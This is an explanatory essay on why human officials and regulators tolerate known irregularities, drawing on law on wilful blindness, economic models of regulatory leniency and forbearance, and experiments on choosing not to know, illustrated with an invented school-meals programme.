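# Why officials tolerate known irregularities in programmes they oversee, and what this means for AI deployments

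## What it means for an official to tolerate a known irregularity

Most programmes, public or private, have overseers, people with both the duty and the power to check a programme and correct it. They may be regulators, senior officials, board members or executives. An irregularity is a breach of the programme's rules or a known fault in how it works. Overseers quite often leave an irregularity alone even when signs of it have reached them and nobody has bribed them to ignore it. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and students of public administration have all tried to explain why. The question arises for a company that runs an AI system much as it does for a ministry that buys school meals.

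In an invented case, an inspector visits the firms that supply a school meals programme and finds that several have sent invoices for food they never delivered. She sends the programme's director a report with the invoices attached. The director files it, and the ministry keeps paying the firms.

An official tolerates an irregularity by leaving it alone after signs of it have reached them. Suppose an inspector reports an irregularity among a programme's suppliers, and the director does nothing to correct it. The director may not have known about it, because the report arrived with forty others and the director only initialled a deputy's summary, which called the problem "paperwork discrepancies". The director may have avoided knowing, by reading the covering note, guessing the rest, and telling the inspector not to bother with the remaining suppliers. Or the director may have known and not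 acted, having read every page and believed it. In the second and third cases, the director tolerated the irregularity. In the first case this is doubtful, because the summary made the irregularity look harmless.

### What would count as evidence

The three directors look alike from outside, because in each case a report sits in a cabinet and money is still going out. To show that a director did not know, an investigator has to trace who received the report, what the deputy left out, and what reached the director's desk. The proof is never quite complete, because someone may have mentioned the invoices to the director in a corridor.

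Avoidance takes more to prove, because the investigator must show both that the director suspected something and that he acted to keep the suspicion from becoming knowledge. The evidence might be a cancelled inspection or an instruction to report by word of mouth. If the director did know, a note he wrote in the margin of page 12 may be enough to prove it. The difficulty is then to establish his motive, because the note doesn't show whether he was afraid of losing his post or afraid that the children would lose their lunches.

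Writers on deliberate ignorance do not always distinguish avoiding information from failing to act on it. Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, discusses a definition by Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, for whom deliberate ignorance is a conscious choice "not to seek or use information". This covers both the director who turns the inspector away and the one who reads everything and files it. Kornhauser himself separates a lack of knowledge from the disregard of knowledge one has, and divides disregard into a weak and a strong form. In weak disregard a person sets the information aside; in strong disregard the person proceeds as if it were false. A director who files the report and turns to other work shows weak disregard. If he then signs a statement to the ministry that the suppliers delivered in full, he shows strong disregard and leaves much better evidence of what he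 did.

The states also differ psychologically. Ceva and Radoilska (2018), in *Responsibility for Reason-Giving*, point out that a wilfully ignorant person only has to avoid evidence he correctly suspects exists, while a self-deceiver has already seen it and must reinterpret it as harmless. Once the director has read the invoices, he can no longer avoid the evidence. If he wants an easy conscience, he has to explain the invoices away, perhaps as a matter of late deliveries. Ceva and Radoilska conclude that wilful ignorance cannot sustain corruption in which a whole office takes part, since everyone there has the evidence to hand. Their argument is conceptual, not empirical, but it seems right for cases where the facts are in plain view. In many programmes they are not, and an overseer two floors up can avoid the evidence for years.

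### Wilful ignorance and wilful blindness

Wilful ignorance means choosing not to learn something that one suspects and could easily find out. *Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) gives the example of a car company's chief executive who suspects, correctly, that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to raise the matter with him again, and not to discuss it with engineers who might know.

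Sarch defines wilful ignorance as having a serious suspicion, short of practical certainty, and deliberately failing to take reasonably available steps to find out more. He thinks a suspicion of 30 or 40 per cent can be enough. An overseer who meant to look into the matter but forgot is negligent at worst. Some philosophers want a wider definition, including Jan Willem Wieland, whom Sarch cites as arguing that a person can be wilfully ignorant without suspecting anything. That would include a director who has arranged his work so that he never becomes suspicious. Such directors surely exist, but an investigator could hardly distinguish them from directors who simply don't know, so the narrower definition is more useful for weighing evidence.

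Under the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat some deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Without it, a law that punished only those who knew would reward people for avoiding finding out. The US Supreme Court stated the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong firm, Pentalpha, had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent.

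The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if both of these are true:

1. The defendant personally believes that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

This test is stricter than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. The appeals court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court found both parts of that standard too loose, and upheld the verdict only because it thought the facts met the stricter test anyway. It inferred Pentalpha's state of mind from what the firm did. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought the fryer worth copying. It copied a model sold abroad, which its chief executive knew would probably carry no US patent markings.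 It also did not tell its own lawyer about the copying, and the justices could think of no motive for this except deniability later.

Telling the inspector to leave the other suppliers alone looks like a deliberate action by the school-meals director. Leaving the report unread probably doesn't count as one, whatever he suspected, although a deliberate omission would be enough under Sarch's definition. Much wilful ignorance consists of omissions and so must fall outside the legal test, which means that a shortage of convictions is weak evidence of how common it is.

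The doctrine is contested even where courts use it. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, describes it as recklessness plus a culpable motive for not finding out, and says the Supreme Court glossed over real differences between lower courts. Some federal appeals courts, as Sarch notes, require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, while others reject that requirement. Simons thinks the doctrine is justifiable in principle, but he wants courts to narrow it sharply or, preferably, suspend it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly. Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying blind.

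### Strategic ignorance

Strategic ignorance, unlike an individual's wilful ignorance, concerns how information moves. People withhold information, filter it or play it down, by choice or by routine, so that nobody has to answer for it. *Managing knowledge, enabling corruption*, a paper from U4, an anti-corruption centre in Norway, uses the term this way. It draws on investigation reports and on 15 interviews with officials of multilateral organisations and donor agencies. The paper describes staff who learn to treat limited sharing as good judgement and come to leave colleagues off messages or keep risks to themselves out of habit. Too much information can have the same effect, since a long report with its main point on page 180 may leave a board as ignorant as no report would.

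The word "strategic" is slightly misleading here because it implies intent. The deputy who wrote "paperwork discrepancies" may have wanted to protect the director, or may have been rushing to summarise forty reports. U4 counts both as strategic ignorance. An inquiry that finds strategic ignorance in an organisation has therefore identified a result but not yet its cause.

Kornhauser shows how far this can go without anyone at the top choosing it. He imagines a sales manager who sends fraudulent figures to a finance chief, who puts them in a report for the chief executive, who then makes false statements in public. It is unclear whether the corporation was ignorant of the fraud, because no one person in it holds everything needed to assign responsibility. He also raises the opposite possibility, that every member of a group knows something but the group cannot act on it because none of them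 knows that the others know. For example, three officials in the ministry might each doubt the invoices and think they are the only one who does.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose that the signs were good and the director, or someone near him, let them lie. There are four main explanations.

Personal gain, meaning money or favours an overseer receives for ignoring an irregularity, is the explanation people think of first. It fits most naturally with knowing without acting. Ceva and Radoilska observe that in cases of individual or occasional corruption, an official may be aware that he is acting for his own gain and deliberately misdescribe his conduct. Where bribery is routine across an institution, they think officials deceive themselves about it instead.

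A career incentive is the effect that acting or not acting on an irregularity has on an overseer's post, promotion, reputation or next job. An overseer can have this incentive without being offered anything. For example, a director may have approved the suppliers involved himself, or may hope for a bigger department.

An overseer may also tolerate an irregularity to keep the programme running. He fears that exposure would threaten the meals or next year's budget, and he might fear this even on the day before he retires, when his career is no longer at stake. U4's account of how senior managers decide which cases to pursue includes both budget continuity and the protection of reputations, which suggests that this motive and the career incentive often occur together. They are hard to distinguish in a director who would lose his post if the programme ended.

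The remaining explanation is that organisations filter out warnings unintentionally. Summaries lose detail, staff in different units do not talk to each other, and the warning never reaches senior officials. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) lists "information pathologies" in public organisations among the main causes of official inaction, alongside the coping behaviour of individuals.

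If the explanations are any good, they should lead to different expectations about the same director.

| Explanation | Who looks away | When | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal gain | Overseers whom the wrongdoer can reach and reward | While the wrongdoing yields enough to share | Detection and penalties; a second person who must approve |
| Career incentive | Overseers with a post or next job at stake | When exposure would reflect on them, or before a reappointment | Credit and protection for those who act |
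| Keeping the programme running | Committed overseers, even with nothing to gain | When the only remedy to hand is a halt | A way to correct the fault while the service goes on |
| Filtering without a motive | Whoever sits at the end of a long reporting chain | When warnings pass through many hands or summaries | Direct access to the original reports |

Filtering differs most clearly from the three motives. If filtering alone is at work, a director who receives the full report with its invoices should act on it, and replacing him without changing the reporting chain should make no difference. If he has a motive, the full report will not make him act. The motives are harder to separate from one another. One would have to vary the stakes one at a time, for instance by comparing overseers near retirement with those seeking promotion, or programmes that can replace a supplier quickly with programmes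 that cannot. Real cases rarely allow such comparisons, and a single case may involve both filtering and a motive. For example, a deputy may soften a summary because he has learned that the director dislikes bad news, so the motive for filtering is the deputy's even though the director benefits.

### When leaving it alone is right

Some directors who file away a report of an irregularity without acting on it are doing their job. Forbearance is a regulator's decision not to use its powers against a known problem, and the reasons for it can be good or bad. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, defines it as "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" and argues that politicians often withhold sanctions to win votes as well as to collect rents. She also distinguishes those who are unwilling to enforce the law from those who are unable to. A director with no power to stop payments is neither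 forbearing nor tolerating the irregularity.

Officials can have good reasons to tolerate an irregularity. The evidence may be weak, as when it comes from one visit by one inspector and the storekeeper might have mislaid the delivery notes. Enforcement may cost more than the breach. If the false invoices come to 400 euros a month and a proper investigation costs 20,000, the ministry would need 50 months to get its money back, though this calculation leaves out what other suppliers will do once they see that nobody checks. A halt may also harm the people the programme is for, if no other firm can cook for the schools before January. McConnell and 't Hart accept that doing nothing can be good policy, and mention the standard advice to avoid knee-jerk responses in a crisis.

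There can be good reasons for deciding not to find out. Simons takes from Sarch the case of a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would keep an effective drug from a great many others. Even if that decision is wrong, it is "nearly justified", and the manufacturer is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing that it will severely harm those few. Deborah Hellman, in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), argues that blindness is culpable if, and only if, the decision to remain blind is unjustified. She has in mind professionals such as lawyers, who may have good reasons not to press a client about the truth. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how defence lawyers rarely ask "Did you do it?" and frame their questions narrowly to preserve deniability. Hellman's test seems right for overseers too, but it gives them much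 less room to remain blind, because their job is to find out.

A forbearing director can show that he is not wilfully ignorant by recording his reasons, setting a review date and telling someone above him. Suppose he writes this note and sends a copy to his superior: "Three suppliers have probably billed for food they did not deliver. No replacement can start before January. I will withhold the disputed sums, keep the meals going and review this on 10 January." A wilfully ignorant director could not write it, because putting the suspicion on paper would remove the deniability he stayed ignorant to keep. The date matters because forbearance, in Holland's sense, is revocable, and a decision that nobody reviews will not be revoked in practice.

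A note like this is good evidence, but it can be wholly or partly faked. Ceva and Radoilska describe officials who present patronage as a matter of trust and efficiency, and an official could use "continuity of service" in the same way. Reasons are stronger evidence if the director wrote them down at the time and if they could turn out to be wrong, as the claim about January could. Disclosure to a superior also means little when the superior would rather not know. U4 suggests asking whether an organisation has a formal process for justifying delays in disclosing risks, and whether the wording or emphasis of a decision record changes between its internal and external versions. If the internal note says "probably billed for food they did not deliver" and the ministry's annual report says "paperwork discrepancies", somebody has gone from tolerating the irregularity to concealing it.

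## Economic models in which looking away pays without a bribe

Economists have long explained officials who go easy on the firms they oversee in two ways. William Niskanen argued that officials exploit their position to get bigger budgets or an easier life, while George Stigler argued that special interests buy the policies they want. Stigler's account gave rise to the theory of capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates in return for present or future benefits. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, objected that neither account fits what public servants tell researchers, which is mostly that they want to do a good job and be noticed for it. She quotes a manager in Britain's National Health Service who, after nearly 20 years there, had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

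The official in Leaver's model has only those two wishes, yet is still too lenient. Leaver calls this minimal squawk behaviour, in which officials make whatever decisions keep interested parties quiet and their own mistakes out of public view. Hilton, who coined the phrase in 1972, was thinking of regulators who hoped for a job in the industry they regulated. Leaver leaves out that motive because legislation has largely closed off such moves. Her regulator instead cares about the opinion of professional peers or of employers elsewhere, so the firm can embarrass the regulator but has nothing to offer.

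### The minimal squawk model

The model has a regulator, a firm and an outside evaluator, who represents the regulator's peers or future employers. The firm, which might be an electricity company, is equally likely to have low or high costs, and only the firm knows which it has. The regulator can be tough, by opening a review to cut the company's prices, or lenient, by leaving prices alone. The firm never prefers toughness, whatever its costs. Toughness is the right choice if costs are low, but not if they are high, because a review would then waste time and money.

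Events then run in this order:

1. The firm announces when it will publish the truth about the regulator's decision and when it will keep quiet.
2. The regulator receives a private signal about the firm's costs and makes her decision. Able regulators get a correct signal more often than less able ones. Each regulator knows how able she is, and nobody else does.
3. The firm publishes or keeps quiet, as it announced.
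4. The evaluator, who has seen the decision and anything the firm published, forms a belief μ, the probability that this regulator is an able one.

The regulator tries to maximise u + δμ, where u is her satisfaction with the decision (W if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), μ is her reputation, and δ is the weight she puts on her reputation.

The firm does best by threatening to publicise the regulator's mistakes only when she has been too tough. If she is tough and the firm says nothing, the evaluator can infer that she was right. The evaluator therefore learns whether a tough decision was correct, but not whether a lenient one was. This seems realistic, because a firm that has kept money it should have lost has no reason to publicise it. Leaver adds that a formal review brings cost data into court whatever the firm does. In the school meals programme, a supplier wrongly accused of false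 invoicing would go to the newspapers, but one who had got away with it would not.

The firm in the model, however, can only reveal the truth or stay silent. Real firms often complain about tough decisions that were correct. If they complained about every tough decision, an evaluator would learn nothing from the complaints and the threat would lose its force. The model works best where outsiders can check a complaint.

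### A worked example

Suppose that half of all regulators are able, and that able regulators read a case correctly 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent. Suppose also that every regulator acts on her reading. For every 100 tough decisions each type makes, able regulators get 90 right and 10 wrong, and less able ones get 60 right and 40 wrong. An evaluator who sees that a tough decision was right therefore puts the chance that the regulator is able at 90 out of 150, or 0.6. If the tough decision was wrong, the chance is 10 out of 50, or 0.2. Both types are lenient equally often, so after a lenient decision the chance stays at 0.5.

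Now suppose a less able regulator receives a signal that costs are low, so she ought to be tough. If she is tough, she has a 60 per cent chance of a reputation of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of 0.2, which averages 0.44. If she is lenient, she keeps 0.5. Toughness therefore lowers her expected reputation by 0.06, but it also raises her chance of being right from 40 to 60 per cent, which is worth 0.2W to her. She prefers leniency when 0.06δ exceeds 0.2W, or when δ is above about 3.3W.

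An able regulator with the same signal expects a reputation of 0.56 from toughness (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 0.5 from leniency. Being tough gives her a chance to show her ability, so she never prefers leniency here, however much she cares about her reputation.

| Regulator and signal | Payoff if tough | Payoff if lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Able, signal says costs are low | 0.9W + 0.56δ | 0.1W + 0.5δ |
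| Less able, signal says costs are low | 0.6W + 0.44δ | 0.4W + 0.5δ |
| Able, signal says costs are high | 0.1W + 0.24δ | 0.9W + 0.5δ |
| Less able, signal says costs are high | 0.4W + 0.36δ | 0.6W + 0.5δ |

The evaluator can't tell more able regulators from less able ones, and expects 75 per cent of tough decisions to be right. The less able regulator knows that only 60 per cent of hers will be. If she is lenient, she avoids being judged against that expectation and can't be caught out, although she still wants to get the case right and does worse by that standard.

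The only stable outcome is for less able regulators to follow their signals some of the time and be lenient regardless the rest of the time, in the proportion that leaves them indifferent between the two. If they were always lenient, only able regulators would ever be tough, and the evaluator would take any tough decision as proof of ability. A tough regulator would then have a reputation of 1, even if the decision was wrong, and a lenient one a reputation of only a third, so a less able regulator with a low-cost signal would choose to be tough. Less able regulators are lenient more often the more they care about reputation.

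With the abilities in this example, Leaver's equations imply that less able regulators let off surprisingly few of the cases in which their signal calls for toughness. The share is about 4 per cent when δ is 5W and about 9 per cent when δ is 10W, and it never rises above about 13 per cent, however large δ is. Even if able regulators never made a mistake and less able ones were barely better than guessing, the share would stay below half. The model can therefore explain why a regulator's decisions lean towards leniency, but not why a regulator never acts at all.

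### Where the squawk model applies

Leaver's model requires a regulator who is unsure of her case. If fuller files raised the accuracy of less able regulators from 60 to 85 per cent, while able ones stayed at 90, the threshold for δ would rise from about 3.3W to 245W. It is hard to imagine anyone caring that much more about reputation than about being right. The model therefore fits the director who has one inspector's report and a storekeeper with a plausible excuse, but fits badly when the director has read every invoice and knows they are false.

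The regulator also has to know that she is a poor judge. A regulator who did not know her own type would expect to be right 75 per cent of the time, just as the evaluator does, and would see no reputational difference between toughness and leniency. An overconfident regulator would prefer to be tough. Some mediocre officials surely know that they are mediocre, but the model requires this self-knowledge to be fairly common among them.

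The most direct test of the model would be to make lenient mistakes as public as tough ones. If the evaluator learned the truth about every decision, a less able regulator with a low-cost signal could expect a reputation of 0.44 from toughness and 0.36 from leniency, so she would follow her signal whatever the value of δ. If officials were still just as lenient then, their leniency must have had a cause other than fear of criticism. Leaver suggests subsidising consumer forums, whose members would have an interest in exposing the mistakes that firms keep quiet about.

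Leaver also predicts that the length of a regulator's term affects her decisions. She enjoys the satisfaction of a good decision only while she is in office, but her reputation stays with her afterwards, so reputation matters relatively more when her term is short. For an interest rate i and a term of T years, Leaver derives δ = 1/((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1). At 5 per cent, δ is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.9 for a five-year one. If W is 1, the threshold of 3.3 lies between these values, so a fifth year in office would be enough to make a less able regulator follow her signals.

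Leaver also builds a version of the model with bribes. Regulators all have the same ability but differ in how much they value a good decision, and the firm pays for leniency when its costs are low. Uncertainty matters here too, because less certain regulators accept smaller bribes. One who reads cases correctly 60 per cent of the time will take a bribe worth just over a third of what a good decision is worth to her, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time holds out for almost nine-tenths. Leaver assumes that longer terms make bribery cheaper because the two sides have time to build trust. In this version, longer terms should therefore mean fewer price reviews when costs fall. Under the squawk model they should mean more, which is what Leaver found in data on American electricity regulators.

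Short fixed terms are a common remedy for corruption, but Leaver's model implies that they can make leniency worse. She doesn't conclude that regulators should have jobs for life, because both bribes and threats may influence them, and firms may have found threats cheaper than bribes under existing rules.

### When acting would expose the overseer's own mistake

The regulator in Leaver's model has no earlier involvement in the cases she decides, but many overseers do. The school meals director may have approved the suppliers, and a bank supervisor often works for the agency that licensed the bank, so closing it means admitting that her agency misjudged it.

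In Boot and Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), the regulator manages its reputation out of private interest. Shapiro and Skeie's *Information Management in Banking Crises* (2013) summarises the model as one in which the regulator has private information about how well it screens banks, and its concern for its reputation may lead it to follow an inefficient closure policy. The model has no bailouts, so the regulator can't protect its reputation by rescuing a bank.

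An invented example shows why such a regulator might put off a closure. Closing a weak bank today would cost the deposit insurance fund 10 million euros. If the regulator leaves it open, the bank has a one-in-three chance of recovering at no cost to anyone, and otherwise it will fail and cost the fund 30 million. Waiting therefore costs 20 million on average, twice as much as closing the bank now. But closure would certainly embarrass the regulator, while waiting gives her a one-in-three chance that nobody will ever find out the bank was in trouble. If the bank does fail, she may have changed jobs by then.

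More evidence doesn't help here the way it does in Leaver's model. The supervisor may be quite certain the bank is unsound, and the clearer its condition, the worse her agency's earlier judgement looks. This model seems a better fit for the director who has read every invoice, provided he approved the suppliers. If he inherited them from a predecessor, he has little to hide and might even gain by exposing them.

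Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, assume the same embarrassment but give the regulator a different motive. They note that forbearance is never the best policy in Boot and Thakor's model, because the regulator there is purely selfish. In Morrison and White's model, the regulator cares only about public welfare and may still leave a bad bank open.

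Depositors can't tell good banks from bad ones and rely on the regulator to keep the bad ones out. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors learn that it is worse at screening than they had thought, so they start to doubt the other banks it licensed and withdraw their money from those too. This can happen even if the other banks hold different assets and never lent to the one that failed. Depositors also leave too readily from society's point of view, because part of the value a bank creates goes to its owners, and depositors ignore that part. By secretly keeping the bad bank open, the regulator wastes some resources on it but may save several other banks that are worth having.

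Morrison and White find that this argument works only for regulators with middling reputations. A regulator with a very good reputation should close the weak bank, because the other banks will survive the bad news. One with a very bad reputation screens banks so poorly that keeping them open does society no good. Secrecy also makes people less willing to deposit money, because they expect the regulator to hide failures. Morrison and White therefore want regulators with very bad reputations to have little discretion and to disclose all their lending. They would allow secrecy for those with middling reputations, and they think it makes no difference for those with very good ones.

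Morrison and White illustrate this with the British bank rescues of the financial crisis. When the Bank of England announced emergency funding for Northern Rock in 2007, depositors queued to take their money out. HBOS and RBS received secret loans and had no such run. When the loans became public, the politician Vince Cable spoke of a "shocking cover-up", but Morrison and White think the secrecy was good for the public. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the secret loans came a year later, after depositors had seen the government guarantee every deposit at Northern Rock, and that alone might have kept them calm.

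A more basic difficulty is that Morrison and White's case for secrecy depends, as they acknowledge, on regulators who can be trusted to act in the public interest. A regulator protecting depositors and one protecting itself both leave the bank open and keep quiet, and secrecy stops outsiders from telling them apart. A ministry could use the same argument about its school meals, perhaps correctly, by saying that parents who heard about three dishonest suppliers would stop trusting the other forty.

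The two motives sometimes lead to different behaviour. If supervisors delay closures to protect themselves, a new supervisor who had no part in the original decision should close the bank sooner. If they delay to protect confidence in other banks, the new supervisor has the same reason to wait, because depositors will still blame the agency. A supervisor with a private motive will also delay when the agency oversees no other banks whose depositors might lose confidence. Morrison and White's account would fail if, after a closure, depositors withdrew only from banks with similar assets or with loans to the failed bank, regardless of who had licensed them.

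A regulator can also leave a bad bank alone to frighten other banks. In Shapiro and Skeie's model, only the regulator knows how costly it finds injecting capital into a bank, and depositors and bankers watch how it acts. Depositors may run if they think no rescue is coming, while bankers may take excessive risks if they think one is. A regulator that could easily afford a rescue may therefore withhold it from a bad bank, so that others will believe rescues are expensive and behave more carefully. Such a regulator would presumably want other banks to notice its inaction, whereas Morrison and White's regulator needs its forbearance to stay hidden.

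Even public-spirited forbearance can encourage more of the trouble it is meant to contain. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015), a preliminary paper, models regulators who forbear in a crisis because closing banks harms society, and who cannot commit beforehand to do otherwise. Banks in the model therefore borrow too much. Suppliers in the school meals programme could likewise come to expect leniency if the director always puts the children's lunches first.

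### When knowing costs more than not knowing

All these regulators have information and must decide what to do about it. Economists find wilful ignorance harder to explain, because in their standard models free information can never make a person worse off on average. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues argue in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that this is because someone who learns a useless fact can act as if they had never heard it. A model of wilful ignorance therefore has to break one of the standard assumptions.

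In an example with invented numbers, the school meals director from earlier thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the invoices are false. Stopping payments is worth 10 to him if they are false and −10 if they are genuine, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he doesn't look into it, he does nothing, because stopping payments would be worth −2 on average. If he can find out for free, he should, because he can then stop payments only when the invoices are false, which is worth 4 on average (0.4 × 10).

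Now suppose that stopping payments also means a fight with the suppliers, which lowers his payoff by 15. Even when the invoices are false, acting leaves him 5 worse off overall, so he would rather do nothing. Looking still does him no harm, since he can look and then do nothing. It starts to harm him when knowing makes inaction worse for him. Suppose that an official who provably knew and did nothing loses 8. If the director looks and finds that the invoices are false, his best option is to stop payments and lose 5. Looking is now worth −2 to him on average (0.4 × −5), and he would give up something to avoid it.

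Nobody has bribed this director, and he puts a fair value on stopping a fraud. The standard result fails because his payoff depends on what he knows, as well as on what he does and what is true. Knowing about a fraud would oblige him to act and remove his excuse for not acting. He prefers not to find out because he already intends to act if he does, so a stiffer penalty for knowing inaction wouldn't change his mind.

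Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, deliberate ignorance is no excuse. If a court imposed the same penalty of 8 on a director who had stayed ignorant of invoices that turned out to be false, his expected penalty would be 3.2, more than the 2 he loses by looking, so he would look. But Kane notes in *Masters of Illusion* that it is hard to prove an accountant's professed ignorance was wilful. If prosecutors succeed only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 1.6 and the director does not look.

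Trimmer and colleagues describe a medical case with a similar structure. Many urologists recommend a blood test for prostate cancer although trials have not shown that screening saves lives, and most of them don't know the evidence, which is freely available online. An American doctor who had studied it, Daniel Merenstein, explained the pros and cons to a patient, who declined the test, later developed advanced cancer, and sued and won damages. A doctor who had never read the research would have ordered the test. Reading the evidence might also put a doctor's income in conflict with his view of himself as a good doctor, since in Germany the test and its consequences bring in about a quarter of an average urologist's earnings. A doctor who passed the evidence on to colleagues might also get a reputation as a troublemaker.

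Ignorance can benefit two overseers more than it would benefit one. Trimmer and colleagues imagine two countries under public pressure to intervene in a war if anyone finds evidence of chemical weapons. Each country would get a payoff of 30 if both intervened, 50 if neither did, and nothing if only one did. They have agreed to intervene if and only if evidence turns up, so neither has any reason to look for it. Two donors who fund the same aid programme might be in this position if proof of fraud would oblige both to suspend it. This explanation would be wrong if the donors were just as reluctant to look when proof of fraud would not oblige them to do anything.

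In other models the excuse is for the person's own benefit. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), whose model Trimmer and colleagues summarise, wanted to explain experiments on "moral wiggle room", in which people decline free information about whether their choice will hurt someone else. The person in the model cares somewhat about others and wants to think of himself as decent. He decides whether to learn how much good an action would do, and then whether to take it. Afterwards he forgets how much he cares and infers it from his own behaviour. Doing nothing in ignorance looks better to him in retrospect than doing nothing with full knowledge. In equilibrium, some moderately decent people choose not to find out and then don't act. Evidence that only thoroughly selfish people avoid information would count against the model.

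The firm being overseen may also prefer ignorance. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) studies a regulator that relies on risk models produced by the banks themselves. A bank can produce several models and show the regulator only some of them. Close monitoring lets the regulator find the others, but it also leads the bank to produce less information. A stricter overseer might therefore end up with records that show fewer problems but also contain less information.

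Models like these can easily be made to explain almost anything. A modeller could add a dislike of bad news to the director's payoffs, then conclude that he avoids reports because he dislikes bad news. Trimmer and colleagues warn against models that only redescribe what they are supposed to explain, and ask for predictions that nobody had before the model. They also point out that when a person's ignorance serves to influence others, that person might still gain by looking in secret, if they could.

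That suggests a way to tell the outward excuse from the inward one, which is to let an overseer read the inspector's report without leaving a trace. If he was afraid of a duty or a lawsuit, he can now read it safely, and he may well want to know how bad things are. If he was protecting his opinion of himself, he will still refuse, because he would know that he had read it. A director who tells his inspector to report by word of mouth has more or less set up this test himself. He wants to know what the inspector found, and worries only that somebody could prove he knew.

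## Laboratory and survey experiments on choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed a game to test whether people who share money in experiments really care what happens to the other person. Experimenters have used the game many times, and it puts people in roughly the position of an overseer who can read a report without leaving a trace.

### The moral wiggle room game

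One player, the chooser, picks option A or B, which decides what she and a stranger receive. She always gets 6 dollars from A and 5 from B. The stranger's payoff also depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Chooser 6, stranger 1 | Chooser 6, stranger 5 |
| Option B | Chooser 5, stranger 5 | Chooser 5, stranger 1 |

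The chooser can see her own payoffs but not the stranger's. She can click a button to find out which version she is playing, at no cost. The experimenters compare her with people who play the conflicting version and can see all the payoffs.

If she doesn't click, either option gives the stranger 3 dollars on average, so she may as well choose the one that pays her 6. If she does anything wrong, it is not clicking. Sarch would presumably call her wilfully ignorant, though she probably wouldn't meet the US Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness.

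In the original experiment, 44 per cent of choosers stayed ignorant. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 published studies that used the game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) declined to look. The rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent.

People avoid the information even when they have no audience. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, by running the game double-blind, so that not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a person. This supports the view that people avoid the information to excuse themselves in their own eyes, since they had nobody else to deceive.

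### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest pooled analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in the original game and its variants. It found that 40 per cent of people avoided the information. Of those who were told the consequences, 55 per cent gave up the extra dollar so that the stranger would get 5. That share fell to 39 per cent when people had to press a button to learn the consequences.

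Some of those who didn't press it may have been bored or confused. Vu addresses this possibility in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People who had asked for the information were 7 percentage points more likely to share than people who had received it without asking. If distraction alone explained ignorance, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to ask, and the two groups would share at the same rate. Vu concludes that some people, though not all, stayed ignorant because they wanted an excuse.

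Her figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the people who didn't ask would have shared if they had been told. About 62 per cent of the people who asked went on to share, and they made up 60 per cent of the total, which accounts for 37 of the 55 points. The other 18 points must come from the 40 per cent who didn't ask, so about 45 per cent of them would have shared if they had known. The estimate is rough because the figures come from separate analyses of different sets of studies, but it implies that people who avoid information are not much more selfish than everyone else.

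The 7-point gap is weaker evidence of excuse-making than it looks. Someone who will take the 6 dollars whatever happens to the stranger has no use for the information, so they may not click. A mixture of selfish people who don't care and decent people who aren't paying attention could produce both the gap and the fall in sharing, without anyone wanting an excuse.

To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how well ignorance works as an excuse while keeping the effort of clicking the same. Grossman and Hua report that when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, people readily click to find out. Experiments with different designs also find that people seek more information when it is less likely to make them feel obliged to act. Inattentive people wouldn't respond to such changes. Grossman and Hua still think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain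 a sizable part of the ignorance, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much.

A few people avoid the information for the opposite reason. They mean to be generous and would rather not learn what their generosity will cost them. Grossman and Hua describe this behaviour as rare and sensitive to small changes in wording or incentives.

### What makes people look

Small changes in how people get information can greatly affect how many choose not to know. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when people stayed ignorant unless they clicked, less common when they had to choose, and least common when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. The school meals director is in the first situation if he has to ask for the inspector's findings, and in the last if they are sent to him automatically. In another experiment, by Grossman, Hua and colleagues, ignorance fell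 from about 70 per cent to about 30 when people decided whether to look at the payoffs before they reached the screen where they divided the money. But the same change had made almost no difference in Grossman's earlier work, and he and Hua can't say why.

Some of the other conditions that Grossman and Hua review resemble those an overseer faces. Time pressure makes ignorance more common, which is worrying for a director with forty reports to read. People look more when the information is cheap or when being fair costs them less. Telling people that the choice concerns corruption has no effect. Observers may also hold an ignorant wrongdoer less responsible than an informed one, so ignorance that an overseer first chose for his own comfort may also protect him from public blame.

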